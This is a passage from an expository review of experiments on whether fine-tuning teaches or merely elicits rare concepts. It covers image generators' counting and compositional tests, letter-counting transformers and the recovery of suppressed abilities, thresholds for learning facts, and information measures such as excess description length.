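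The counting results also contradict the 2023 advice to keep training after the model has mastered its training classes. With 10,000 images, the U-Net's counts were mostly right after 2,000 steps, but by 20,000 steps it drew too few objects, even though its images remained sharp and its training loss kept falling. Sethi and colleagues saw the opposite in a counting model whose circles lay on a regular lattice. Its accuracy rose from 14 percent after 30,000 steps to 100 percent after about 200,000, while its training loss barely moved. In both studies the loss was a poor guide to counting accuracy, presumably because one missing object affects only a small part of the picture.

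### Combinations missing from the data

Jeong and colleagues arranged ten values of one concept and ten of another in a grid so they could vary the number of missing combinations without making any single concept rarer. They removed one, three, five or eight diagonals, leaving out between 10 and 80 percent of the pairs. Every value remained as common as the others, and the total number of images stayed about the same.

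Accuracy on the missing pairs fell in all three tasks as their number grew. It fell least in attribution and most in spatial relations. Larger datasets helped but did not prevent the decline, and longer training did not improve accuracy further. In attribution and counting, the errors were usually near misses, such as red instead of purple or one object too many. In spatial relations, the model placed the sphere at angles that seemed unrelated to the request. In another version, which paired everyday things such as laptops and horses, the model often drew only one of the two objects when the pair was new.

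These results fit those of Sethi and colleagues, who found that six colours per shape were enough and two were not. Removing eight diagonals leaves each value with two partners, while removing three leaves seven. The 2023 model's success with two values per concept is probably a favourable case rather than what to expect from a model that has to handle hundreds of colours and objects.

Sethi and colleagues compared datasets of equal size to separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. With 15,000 images, increasing the combinations of colour and shape from 8 to 24 cut the images of each combination from 1,875 to 625, yet accuracy on unseen combinations rose. Wider coverage also helped with most other pairs of concepts. The model drew the right number of objects in 38 percent of unseen cases when the data contained a quarter of the combinations of colour and count, and in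 97 percent when it contained three quarters, although the total number of images also grew in this comparison. The exception was shape and count, where even wider coverage failed, mostly because the model drew objects that touched and merged.

The studies' results with text appear to conflict. Jeong and colleagues got somewhat better results on unseen pairs when they replaced their codes with a pretrained text encoder. When Sethi and colleagues made the same kind of change, accuracy fell from 97 to 13 percent on circle sizes between those used in training, and text also hurt Farid and colleagues' models. The results probably differ because the text replaced different things. Jeong and colleagues' codes gave every value an unrelated slot, so the code for five was no closer to six than to one, whereas Sethi and colleagues supplied the size itself as a number. Text carries more information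 about which values are similar than unrelated slots do, but less than exact numbers.

### Values outside the trained range

A repair may also have to extend a concept beyond anything in the data, for example to larger objects or higher counts. Sethi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 images for each of four concepts. Every model in the table had perfect accuracy on the values it had trained on. The last column gives the mean accuracy outside the training range, with the standard deviation over ten training runs for rotation and three for each of the other concepts. The runs for each concept differed only in their random seed.

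| Concept | Trained values | Test values outside the range | Images per trained value | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 625 | 51.5% ± 7.5 |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | at least 4 pixels beyond that | about 10 | 29.7% ± 16.8 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining angles | about 37 | 68.0% ± 28.9 |
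| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | about 1,667 | 52.5% ± 34.5 |

The models did far better on new values between the trained ones, scoring 97 percent for size and position and 100 percent for rotation. Outside the trained range, counting and rotation results varied widely between runs, so the averages are misleading. One of the three counting runs failed on everything except zero circles.

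These percentages also depend on how far the tests go beyond the training range. For size, all three runs succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Runs with other training ranges had different limits. A model trained on radii of 11 to 26 pixels still succeeded at 32, so the network itself is not limited to 24 pixels.

Sethi and colleagues found that adding images from inside the range did not help. When they increased the datasets from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps, accuracy outside the range changed no more than it did between random seeds. A developer who wants larger circles would presumably have to fine-tune on larger circles, though they did not test this.

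A request outside the training range can also disrupt concepts that the model otherwise handles well. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, an unfamiliar position reduced shape accuracy from 100 to 32 percent, although the shapes were familiar. Colour accuracy stayed at 100 percent. A failure to generate an unusual scene therefore doesn't show which of the scene's concepts the model lacks.

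### Relative imbalance and absolute scarcity

Okawa and colleagues found that a model needs a minimum number of examples of a concept before it can vary that concept, whereas Jeong and colleagues found that skewed data made little difference for colours and angles. The first result concerns absolute scarcity, where a concept has few examples, and the second concerns relative imbalance, where a concept has a small share of the data compared with other classes, so the two may be compatible even though they seem to conflict.

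| Experiment | Images of the rarest class or value | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues, one class varied | 0 to 300 | rises with the number | colour starts to vary at about 10 images, shape at a higher number |
| Jeong and colleagues, skewed 2,000 | 60 | 3% | high scores, but mostly copies |
| Jeong and colleagues, skewed 10,000 | 300 | 3% | colours and angles succeed, counting fails |
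| Jeong and colleagues, skewed 50,000 | 1,500 | 3% | colours and angles succeed, counting fails |
| Jeong and colleagues, skewed 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% | all three tasks succeed |
| Sethi and colleagues, position | about 10 | 0.1% | trained positions succeed |
| Farid and colleagues, coloured shapes | 1,500 | 25% | depends on labels and training objective |
| Park and colleagues, coloured circles | 2,048 | 33% | ordinary requests fail in some runs |

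In the skewed datasets of Jeong and colleagues, the rarest class always made up 3 percent of the images. Counting recovered as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 100,000 images, although the imbalance stayed the same, so the problem was the number of images in the rare class rather than its share. At 10,000 images, the rarest class had 300 images in the skewed dataset and 1,000 in the uniform one, but this difference had little effect on colours and angles.

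Okawa and colleagues' threshold for colour is far below the 60 images in the smallest skewed dataset. With that dataset, the model copied training images, which hid what it had learned. Okawa and colleagues also found that unseen combinations need more examples than the training classes do, whereas the tests of skew used only classes from the training data. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model fails to learn a concept when it has fewer than some minimum number of examples, but above that minimum a moderate imbalance does little harm.

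The minimum number of examples differs from concept to concept, even for models of similar size. Ten images per position were enough for Sethi and colleagues because neighbouring positions look alike, so each image also helps the model learn the positions around it. A thousand images for each number of spheres were too few for Jeong and colleagues' counting models.

These results also don't show that imbalance is harmless in large models. A ratio of 7.5 to 1 is mild compared with web data, where Jeong and colleagues found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of", and many concepts are far rarer. Small experiments also repeat their data many times. Jeong and colleagues' models processed about 41 million images in a full run, counting repeats, so a class with a 3 percent share came up about 1.2 million times, whether it had 60 different images or 3,000. A web-scale run repeats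 its data far less. If 500 of a billion images showed tapirs, those images would come up only 500 times in each pass, and most of the model's updates would come from images of other things.

This distinction helps to predict when fine-tuning will work. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a generator on the same 500 tapir pictures. Their share of the training data rises from one in two million to nearly all of it, but the number of different tapirs stays the same. Fine-tuning could help if the base model had trained on the pictures for too few steps to learn from them. If the 500 pictures don't contain enough variety, the developer needs new ones, unless the base model can generalize from similar animals. None of the four studies tested this directly by varying the two kinds of rarity separately and then fine-tuning the resulting models.

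### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned a large model to see whether counting is also fragile there. They used LoRA to train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a public text-to-image model, on 1,500 captioned images from SPEC, a dataset for testing how well models match images to text. Some captions gave a number of objects, such as four computer mice or nine bears, and others gave a position, such as a cup on top of a chair. The researchers trained separate models on counting and spatial relations, then tested each with its training prompts, using an object detector to check the generated images.

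The training loss fell in both cases. Accuracy on spatial relations rose during training, while accuracy on counting got worse. The result was the same with other learning rates and other sizes of the added matrices.

The test prompts also appeared in training, so the decline in counting wasn't a failure to generalise to new requests. It also differs from the overwriting of 2023, because here the model got worse at the task in its fine-tuning data. The decline resembles that of the small counting models, which also had too few images to learn from and got worse during training while their loss fell. But the comparison is loose, because this experiment used LoRA, pretrained weights and richer pictures.

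The improvement in spatial relations is hard to classify. Stable Diffusion 3 may already have been able to place objects and learned to respond better to phrases such as "on the left of", or it may have memorised arrangements for these particular prompts. Testing prompts with new pairs of objects would help distinguish these explanations. For counting, Jain and colleagues' retraining test could show whether the old ability remained.

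The experiment doesn't support the idea that a small extra dataset reliably fixes a concept the model handles poorly, but it doesn't rule out teaching counting through fine-tuning. In the small models, counting recovered with 100,000 images or with objects in fixed positions, but Jeong and colleagues tried neither remedy on Stable Diffusion 3.

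## Controlled experiments with small language models

Jain and colleagues used small language models that count letters to make a comparison missing from the image studies. They made a concept rare in one model's pretraining data and common in another's, then fine-tuned both models on it. They also checked whether a model that improves at a rare task has learned the task or only a shortcut, and whether it keeps its earlier abilities.

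### Counting a rare letter

Each training example contains a string of 250 letters (a, b or c) generated by a formal grammar. Symbols before the string specify a task and a letter, and the answer comes after the string. In the counting task, the answer is the number of times the specified letter occurs in the last 40 letters of the string. The rest of pretraining consists of four other tasks, such as finding where a letter occurs for the sixth time. The model is a transformer with about 3 million weights, trained for up to 200,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³.

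The share of counting examples that involved counting b's was 0.1%, 10% or 30%. Every string contains plenty of b's, so only the request to count them is rare. If pretraining used batches of 96 strings, as fine-tuning did, the lowest share amounts to about 3,800 requests to count b's, compared with 3.8 million to count a's.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model only to count b's, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. They added b's to none, half, 80 percent or all of the fine-tuning strings so that each of those strings had exactly one more b than a. For these strings, the model can count the b's directly or take a shortcut by counting the a's, as it learned to do in pretraining, and adding one. The string "bacbabccba", for example, has three a's and four b's, so both methods give 4. If the sixth letter is changed to an a, the string has four a's and three b's, so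 the right answer is 3 but the shortcut gives 5.

The table shows how often the fine-tuned models counted b correctly in strings where the shortcut fails. The last four columns differ in how many of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. All results are percentages.

| Share of requests for b | Pretraining steps | Correct before fine-tuning | Learning rate | None | Half | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
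| 0.001 | 200,000 | 27.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 51.8 | 23.7 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 200,000 | 27.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 99.8 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 15.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 56.8 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 15.8 | 10⁻⁵ | 99.8 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 99.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 99.9 | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 200,000 | 99.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.9 |
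| 0.3 | 200,000 | 99.9 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.6 |

At the lowest learning rate, the model that had rarely counted b mostly used the shortcut. When 80 percent of its fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut, it correctly answered 99.7 percent of the test strings that allowed it but only 8.9 percent of those that didn't. After full pretraining with b at a share of 0.1 or 0.3, the model avoided the shortcut unless every fine-tuning string allowed it.

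The model learned to count the rare letter properly when the learning rate was at least 10⁻⁵ and some of the fine-tuning strings contradicted the shortcut. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, it reached 99.8 percent even when only a fifth of the strings contradicted it. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities, but a rise from 27 to nearly 100 percent is a large change in what the model can do. The improvement could still be partly elicitation, because the model could already count the letter "a" and may only have had to apply the same mechanism to another letter.

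The fine-tuning dataset was also large. Ten thousand batches of 96 come to 960,000 strings, counting any repeats, which is about 250 times as many requests for b as pretraining would have included. The result shows that fine-tuning can teach a rare task, but not that a few dozen examples would be enough.

### Frequency or prior ability?

The third column of the table complicates the comparison between rare and common letters. Jain and colleagues write that performance on b was not high before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have taught the model to count it. But their detailed results show that after 200,000 steps of pretraining with a share of 0.1, the base model already counted b correctly 99.9 percent of the time. In those rows the model could already do the task before fine-tuning and, as would be expected, kept using the same method afterward.

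In the rows for 50,000 steps, b had a share of 0.1, a hundred times the lowest share, but pretraining ended before the model had learned to count it. Fine-tuning then produced almost the same results as when b was rare, with the same reliance on the shortcut at the low learning rate. Frequency seems to have mattered in this experiment mainly because it determined whether the base model could count b when fine-tuning began. Developers may therefore predict the results of fine-tuning better by testing the base model than by counting examples in its training data.

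When every fine-tuning string allowed the shortcut, even models that had counted b almost perfectly lost the ability, or at least stopped using it. One model's accuracy fell from 99.9 to 3.6 percent. Training probably replaced a method that already gave the right answers because the added b's made the strings unusual. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at the lowest rate on strings without the one-letter difference, the same base model got only 84 percent of the strings with the difference right, so the shortcut could improve accuracy. As with the confounded shapes, the examples did not favor the right rule over the shortcut.

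The pattern also held when the task was finding a letter's sixth occurrence, though the rare letter was harder to learn. At 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached 85 percent without the shortcut in the data and 67 percent when four fifths of the strings allowed it. The detailed results give one figure per condition and no measure of variation across runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

### What happened to the old ability

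Fine-tuning did not include counting a, and the models got worse at it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, without the shortcut in the data, accuracy on a fell from 100 percent to 10 percent in the model for which b had been rare. It fell only to 85 percent when b's share was 0.1 and to 97.5 percent when it was 0.3. Jain and colleagues ran several tests to find out whether the models had lost the ability or just stopped using it. They concluded that fine-tuning had usually added a wrapper that redirected the old ability.

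They first used each neuron's weights, and the effect of those weights on the error, to look for neurons whose removal should reduce the model's errors in counting a. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, where b had been rare in the training data, deleting 5 to 15 of these neurons restored much of the accuracy on a, while accuracy on b fell. Deleting so few neurons is unlikely to create a counting mechanism, so the recovery is good evidence that the mechanism for counting a was still there.

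They also trained linear readouts on the output of each of the model's six blocks. In most cases these readouts recovered the count of a about as well as they did from the base model. The readouts did worse on the model for which b had been rare, fine-tuned at 10⁻⁵. This is also the case in which fine-tuning had to teach the model to count b and succeeded.

In a variant of the experiment, the model learned three symbols for "count" in pretraining, two of which appeared only with a. Fine-tuning used the third symbol to ask for b. Afterwards the model failed to count a when asked with that symbol, but it counted a perfectly when asked with either of the other two, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. Jain and colleagues intended this as a simple version of jailbreaking, in which an unusual prompt makes a chatbot do something that fine-tuning had suppressed.

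The most direct test was reverse fine-tuning, which trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again. If *b* had been common in pretraining, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If *b* had been rare, it took about 3,000. For comparison, a model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining but not *a* took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher of the two learning rates. The quick return suggests that the ability had survived where *b* had been common. Where *b* had been rare, the advantage over the comparison model was much smaller, and could also mean that the model had lost part of the ability and had to relearn it.

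Jain and colleagues tried to suppress the capability deliberately by training a model to give the count of b whenever it was asked for the count of a, but reverse fine-tuning restored the right answers about as quickly as before.

The researchers repeated the tests on models built with Tracr, which translates a hand-written procedure into transformer weights, so they knew exactly how the models counted. After fine-tuning on strings that allowed the shortcut, the models still attended to the a's, and deleting a single weight could raise accuracy on the a's by more than 60 percentage points. But after fine-tuning at a very high learning rate, reverse fine-tuning at a low rate no longer restored the old ability. Wrappers therefore result from fine-tuning at the lower learning rates that are normally used.

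These methods suit models whose tasks the researchers designed. *TuCo* (2025), which introduces a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a single answer from a large language model, calls the analysis "bespoke" for this reason.

A simpler remedy for the loss was to mix pretraining data into fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues tried mixtures in which 50, 10 or 0.1 percent of the examples came from pretraining. The models learned to count b about equally well with each mixture, and they kept more of their accuracy on a when the share of pretraining examples was higher.

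### Teaching a model to write plot twists

Counting letters is very different from using ordinary language, so Jain and colleagues also used TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions that list features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. They pretrained models with 91 million parameters on these stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists.

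Researchers took models whose pretraining had included stories with twists and fine-tuned them in three ways. The first used only stories without twists. The second also replaced the instruction to include foreshadowing with an instruction to include a twist. The third added the twist instruction to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore it. The researchers then trained all the models on stories with twists. For comparison, they gave the same training to a control model pretrained without such stories.

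The table shows the percentage of generated stories that contained a twist, for the models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate. A version of GPT-3.5 trained to detect twists, with 92 percent accuracy, classified the stories.

| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories without twists | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Foreshadowing relabelled as twists | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
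| Twist instruction on stories without twists | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Jain and colleagues stress how quickly the first three models recovered, but the control model in the last row matters more for whether fine-tuning can teach a new capability. It went from 12 to 81 percent in 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as its pretraining took. Fine-tuning gave it a feature that was missing from its pretraining data, though more slowly than it restored the feature in the other models.

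The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since both models started at 12 percent. The model that had seen twists in pretraining was well ahead after 300 steps, but the two were level after 3,000. However, the samples appear to have been small. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure. One story would then change a figure by about six points, and the gap between 44 and 31 percent after 30 steps would come from two stories.

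The control model did not catch up in every respect, as its prediction error on stories with twists stayed higher than the other models'. Twists also may not have been entirely new to it, because the researchers removed stories by their labels, and a story without the label may still contain a surprise. The model could also already write about events, characters and changes of fortune, so it may have learned to combine these familiar elements in a new way. Learning an unknown person's name or birthday is different, because nothing else in the data helps to predict it.

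### Facts that fall below a threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that how often a model must encounter a fact in pretraining to learn it depends on the fact's share of the data. A small increase in this share can take a model from learning almost none of the facts to learning most of them.

They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They mixed these with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained Pythia language models from scratch. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million weights after 32 billion tokens, averaged over three runs.

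| Biographies' share of the data | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens, so that the model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. At a share of 45 percent, the model recalled 58 percent of the facts after about 450 passes through the biographies.

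This seems to contradict the experiments with skewed image data, where the number of different examples mattered and a moderately low share did little harm. The results may differ because of how much the models had to store. The image networks had to learn only a few kinds of simple scene, and pictures of one colour or angle help a network to draw others. Invented biographies are random, so learning one person's birthplace doesn't help a model predict another's, and each fact takes up capacity the model could use for something else.

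Gu and colleagues base their explanation on this competition for room. They assume that a fully trained model can store a fixed amount of information, M, and that training allocates this capacity to minimize total prediction error. Web text contains some very common patterns and many less common ones, so each additional unit of capacity used for web text reduces error by less than the one before. The benefit of using capacity for a fact depends on how often the fact appears. As long as using a unit for web text reduces error more, the best allocation gives the fact no capacity at all. A slight increase in the fact's frequency or the model's size can then make the fact worth storing.

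If the error on web text falls with capacity in proportion to M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which the model learns a fact is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

In their experiments, α was about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. To measure the exponent directly, they gave 10,000 biographies widely different frequencies and found the frequency below which models of each size stopped recalling them. The measured exponent was 1.15, close to the prediction. On that estimate, a model twice as large can learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

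Gu and colleagues found a similar jump beyond facts about people when they mixed web text with exercises on the slope of a line through two points. They also saw the jump in models with up to 6.9 billion weights, although they had to use fewer biographies and much shorter training runs. They expect it to be less visible in real collections such as Wikipedia, whose contents vary in difficulty and would therefore have different frequency thresholds.

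The theory predicts that if a model trains on the facts alone, with no web text competing for capacity, the amount it learns rises steadily with its size, without a threshold. Fine-tuning could therefore teach facts that the base model failed to learn even though they appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data. But training on facts alone may overwrite other abilities, and mixing in old data to prevent this lowers the facts' share of the training data again.

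Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they continued pretraining a Pythia model with 410 million weights on a mix of real Wikipedia biographies and the kind of data it was originally trained on. When biographies made up 10 or 15 percent of the mix, the model learned them slowly. At 20 percent, its predictions on ordinary text got so much worse that the researchers stopped the run early. Mixing in old data had little downside in the letter-counting experiment, but that task consists of one rule, whereas these biographies described 275,000 people.

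Two changes to the data helped the model learn more facts. One was to discard half of the biographies while keeping their total share of the data at 10 percent. This doubled the frequency of those that remained, and the model learned four times as many facts. The other was to add short lines with only a person's name, birth date and occupation, which took fewer tokens per fact. When these lines amounted to 30 percent of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A developer whose model fails to absorb many rare facts may therefore do better with fewer facts or shorter texts than with longer training.

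### When uneven training helps

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks and got better results when one of the tasks was scarce at first.

The model receives four strings of five symbols, each with an answer, and then a fifth string without one. The answer is either the first or the last symbol of the string, and the model has to infer which rule applies from the four examples. If "kqzbn" gives k and "fhdsi" gives f, then "jaegm" should give j. Under the balanced schedule, half of the training sequences followed each rule throughout training. Under the uneven schedule, 90 percent followed the last-symbol rule at first, falling gradually to 50 percent.

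All 100 models trained on the uneven schedule learned to apply both rules to new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced schedule did. The rest stayed near 50 percent accuracy, because they had learned that the answer was either the first or the last symbol but not how to tell which. The training set had only 20,000 sequences, and the unsuccessful models seem to have memorised it.

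However, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. When Bruijns and colleagues generated new sequences for every pass, which leaves little to memorise, 19 of 20 models succeeded with the uneven schedule and none of 20 with the balanced one. The proportions also didn't need to change during training. All five models trained with a fixed ratio of 15 to 85 learned both rules, though more slowly. Apparently it helps to learn one rule before the other.

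The schedule also affected later fine-tuning. The researchers taught the successful models to refuse one of the two tasks by replacing its answers with a refusal symbol, while one tenth of the fine-tuning sequences kept the second task's normal answers. Models with uneven pretraining refused the first task and continued to perform the second. Models with balanced pretraining at first refused many examples of both, and their accuracy on the second task fell before recovering.

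To explain this, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removed its information about the particular sequence. In models with balanced pretraining, accuracy dropped to 52 percent on the first-symbol task and 43 percent on the last-symbol task, so both tasks depended on that layer. In models with uneven pretraining, accuracy dropped to 2 percent on the first-symbol task but stayed at 99 percent on the last-symbol task. The two tasks relied mainly on different parts of the network in these models, so fine-tuning could change one without much affecting the other.

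A second experiment used invented descriptions of people, with rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". Some of the training sentences broke the rules. For one group of models, the share of these sentences stayed at 40 percent throughout training. For the other, it rose from 5 to 80 percent, but the total number was the same. After fine-tuning on sentences that obeyed the rules, both groups rarely broke them in text they generated freely. But when a prompt named Alice and asked for her job, the models trained on the constant share were more likely to answer wrongly.

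These results don't mean that rare concepts are easy to learn. Even with the fixed ratio of 15 to 85, the less common rule appeared in about 3,000 of the 20,000 sequences, a far larger share than one counting request in a thousand, and the models trained on the data for many passes.

The results on interference are harder to reconcile with those of Jain and colleagues, whose models kept their old ability best when the two letters had been closest to equally common in pretraining. This may be because a symbol told the letter-counting models which letter to count, so the network could keep the two requests apart from the start. The models of Bruijns and colleagues had to work out the rule from examples, and with balanced training they came to use the same part of the network for both tasks. Neither study varied whether the model was told which task to do, and Bruijns and colleagues caution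 that it is not yet clear whether the effect occurs in larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

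## Mathematical accounts of elicitation and teaching

Jain and colleagues knew what their base models could do because they had designed the pretraining data. For models trained on web data, researchers need other ways to tell elicitation from teaching. Some have calculated how long a model should take to learn several abilities together, how much information fine-tuning adds, and how far a reward can shift a model's answers.

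### Learning several abilities at once

Okawa and colleagues offer a toy formula to explain why their model started drawing small blue triangles so suddenly. Suppose a model must learn n separate abilities, such as control over shape, size and colour, and has a probability p of learning each one at any training step. It misses a given ability t times in a row with probability (1 − p)^t, so it has learned that ability by step t with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. To draw the new combination it needs all n abilities. If it learns them independently, the probabilities multiply:

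P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1 and t = 20, the model has learned any single ability with probability 0.88, but all three with probability 0.68. The number of steps needed grows slowly with the number of abilities. To have learned all of them with probability 0.9, the model needs 22 steps for one ability, 44 for ten and 66 for a hundred.

A rare concept presumably has a lower p than the others. With a separate rate for each ability, the formula becomes

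P = (1 − (1 − p₁)^t) × (1 − (1 − p₂)^t) × … × (1 − (1 − pₙ)^t).

If two of the three abilities keep p = 0.1 and the other has p = 0.01, P after 20 steps falls from 0.68 to 0.14, and reaching 90 percent takes 230 steps instead of 32. The slow ability accounts for nearly all of that time, so the combined curve is hardly steeper than the curve for the slow ability alone. The formula therefore explains a sudden jump best when several abilities develop at similar rates. In the experiment with shapes they did not, as colour lagged behind.

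The formula can overestimate the effect of fine-tuning because it assumes that a model never forgets an ability. Suppose a developer takes the model with P = 0.14 and fine-tunes it for 20 steps on the rare concept alone, which raises that concept's rate to 0.1. The formula then gives P = 0.69. If overwriting gave the model a 2 percent chance of losing each of the two old abilities at every fine-tuning step, P would reach only 0.31. Overwriting can also break the assumption of independence, since learning the new concept may destroy the old abilities.

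The formula also implies that a model will learn anything with a positive p if training lasts long enough. Gu and colleagues' results contradict this, since their language model recalled almost none of the invented biographies in its training data after training on each about 3,000 times. For the model trained on the confounded set of shapes, p for the right rule may have been close to zero. The formula takes p as given, so experiments are needed to find how p depends on concept frequency.

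### Measuring the information that fine-tuning adds

Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing elicitation from teaching by how much information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the loss on each example, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

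To compute EDL, researchers record the loss on each of n examples just before the model trains on it, and add these losses up. They then finish training, which may take several more passes through the data, and measure the average loss L on new test examples. The measure is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trained on it. The table shows two invented runs with five examples each, in bits. Both models end with a test loss of 0.4.

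| Base model | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₃ | ℓ₄ | ℓ₅ | Sum | 5 × L | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Lacks the ability | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The two models start and finish with the same loss, but one needs a single example to pick out the right behaviour, while the other improves gradually and absorbs about three times as much information.

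The word "description" comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of the base model and the same five questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, and both people train their copies on each answer as it arrives. The message takes as many bits as the sum of the losses. After training, five new answers would take 5 × L bits. The difference is the information the weights have gained from the message.

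EDL should be zero when the answers are random. If each question has four equally likely answers, encoding the answers to a hundred examples takes 200 bits before training. Encoding the answers to a hundred new ones still takes 200 bits afterwards, even if the model has memorised the old ones. EDL can be negative if memorising makes the model overconfident on new questions.

A single example can be enough for elicitation. A base model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "A simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the user wants. If the model gives equal probability to eight rules and only one fits the example, the example identifies the rule, and the model's loss on it is 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues state that a yes-or-no answer can add at most 1 bit to EDL. That limit holds on average over the eight rules, but a single answer can exceed it. If only one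 rule predicts "yes", the model gives "yes" a probability of one eighth, so its loss on that answer is 3 bits.

A single value of EDL is hard to interpret because it depends on the training settings. For example, a lower learning rate keeps the early losses high for longer, which raises EDL even for the same base model. Donoway and colleagues therefore fix the settings and track how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, it rises at first because each example makes the next ones more useful. Learning the answer format can disturb this pattern, so they advise counting only the loss on the answer itself.

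EDL measures how much prediction improves, regardless of the cause. A shortcut that works on the test set raises EDL just as the right rule would, so Jain and colleagues' letter-counting model could have had a high EDL by counting the wrong letter. Overwriting affects EDL only if the test set includes the old tasks.

### Why rare concepts barely move the average

If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by 1 bit on 1 percent of inputs, its average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. A low EDL on a mixed test set can therefore mean either that the model already had the ability or that it learned something new that applies to few inputs. Testing on the rare concept alone avoids this ambiguity.

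Donoway and colleagues also calculate what happens when a task consists of K separate, equally common concepts. They assume that the model learns each concept from one example, and that this lowers its loss by Δ bits whenever the concept comes up again. If examples arrive at random, the average number needed to meet every concept is

K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

or about 29 for ten concepts. If one of the ten makes up only a thousandth of the data, the average rises to about 1,000, nearly all of it spent waiting for the rare one.

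After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

For ten equally common concepts worth 1 bit each, this gives the following values.

| Examples | Concepts met | EDL (bits) | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 83% | 5.4 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 95% | 8.0 | 0.27 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 0.10 |

EDL per example rises to a peak at about 1,790 examples and then falls, a pattern that Donoway and colleagues associate with teaching. By the same calculation, a concept with a share of one in a thousand has its own peak at about 1,790 examples. By then the model has long since learned the nine common concepts, and the rare one adds too little to stop the fall in EDL per example. The curve for the whole dataset would look like elicitation even though the model was learning something new.

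Real networks usually need more than one example of each concept. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, the model needed about ten pictures of large blue circles before it started to vary colour. Concepts also overlap, so learning one can make another easier to learn. The calculation leaves out this effect.

### Changing a handful of numbers

If elicitation takes few bits, changing very few weights should be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tests this by fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen weights of a language model and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the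 gap closed. These counts are upper limits on the number needed, since a better choice of weights might do the same with fewer.

A hundred 16-bit numbers take up 200 bytes, which seems far too little to hold a new skill. Another possible explanation is that part of the gap came from answer format, which also takes little information to learn.

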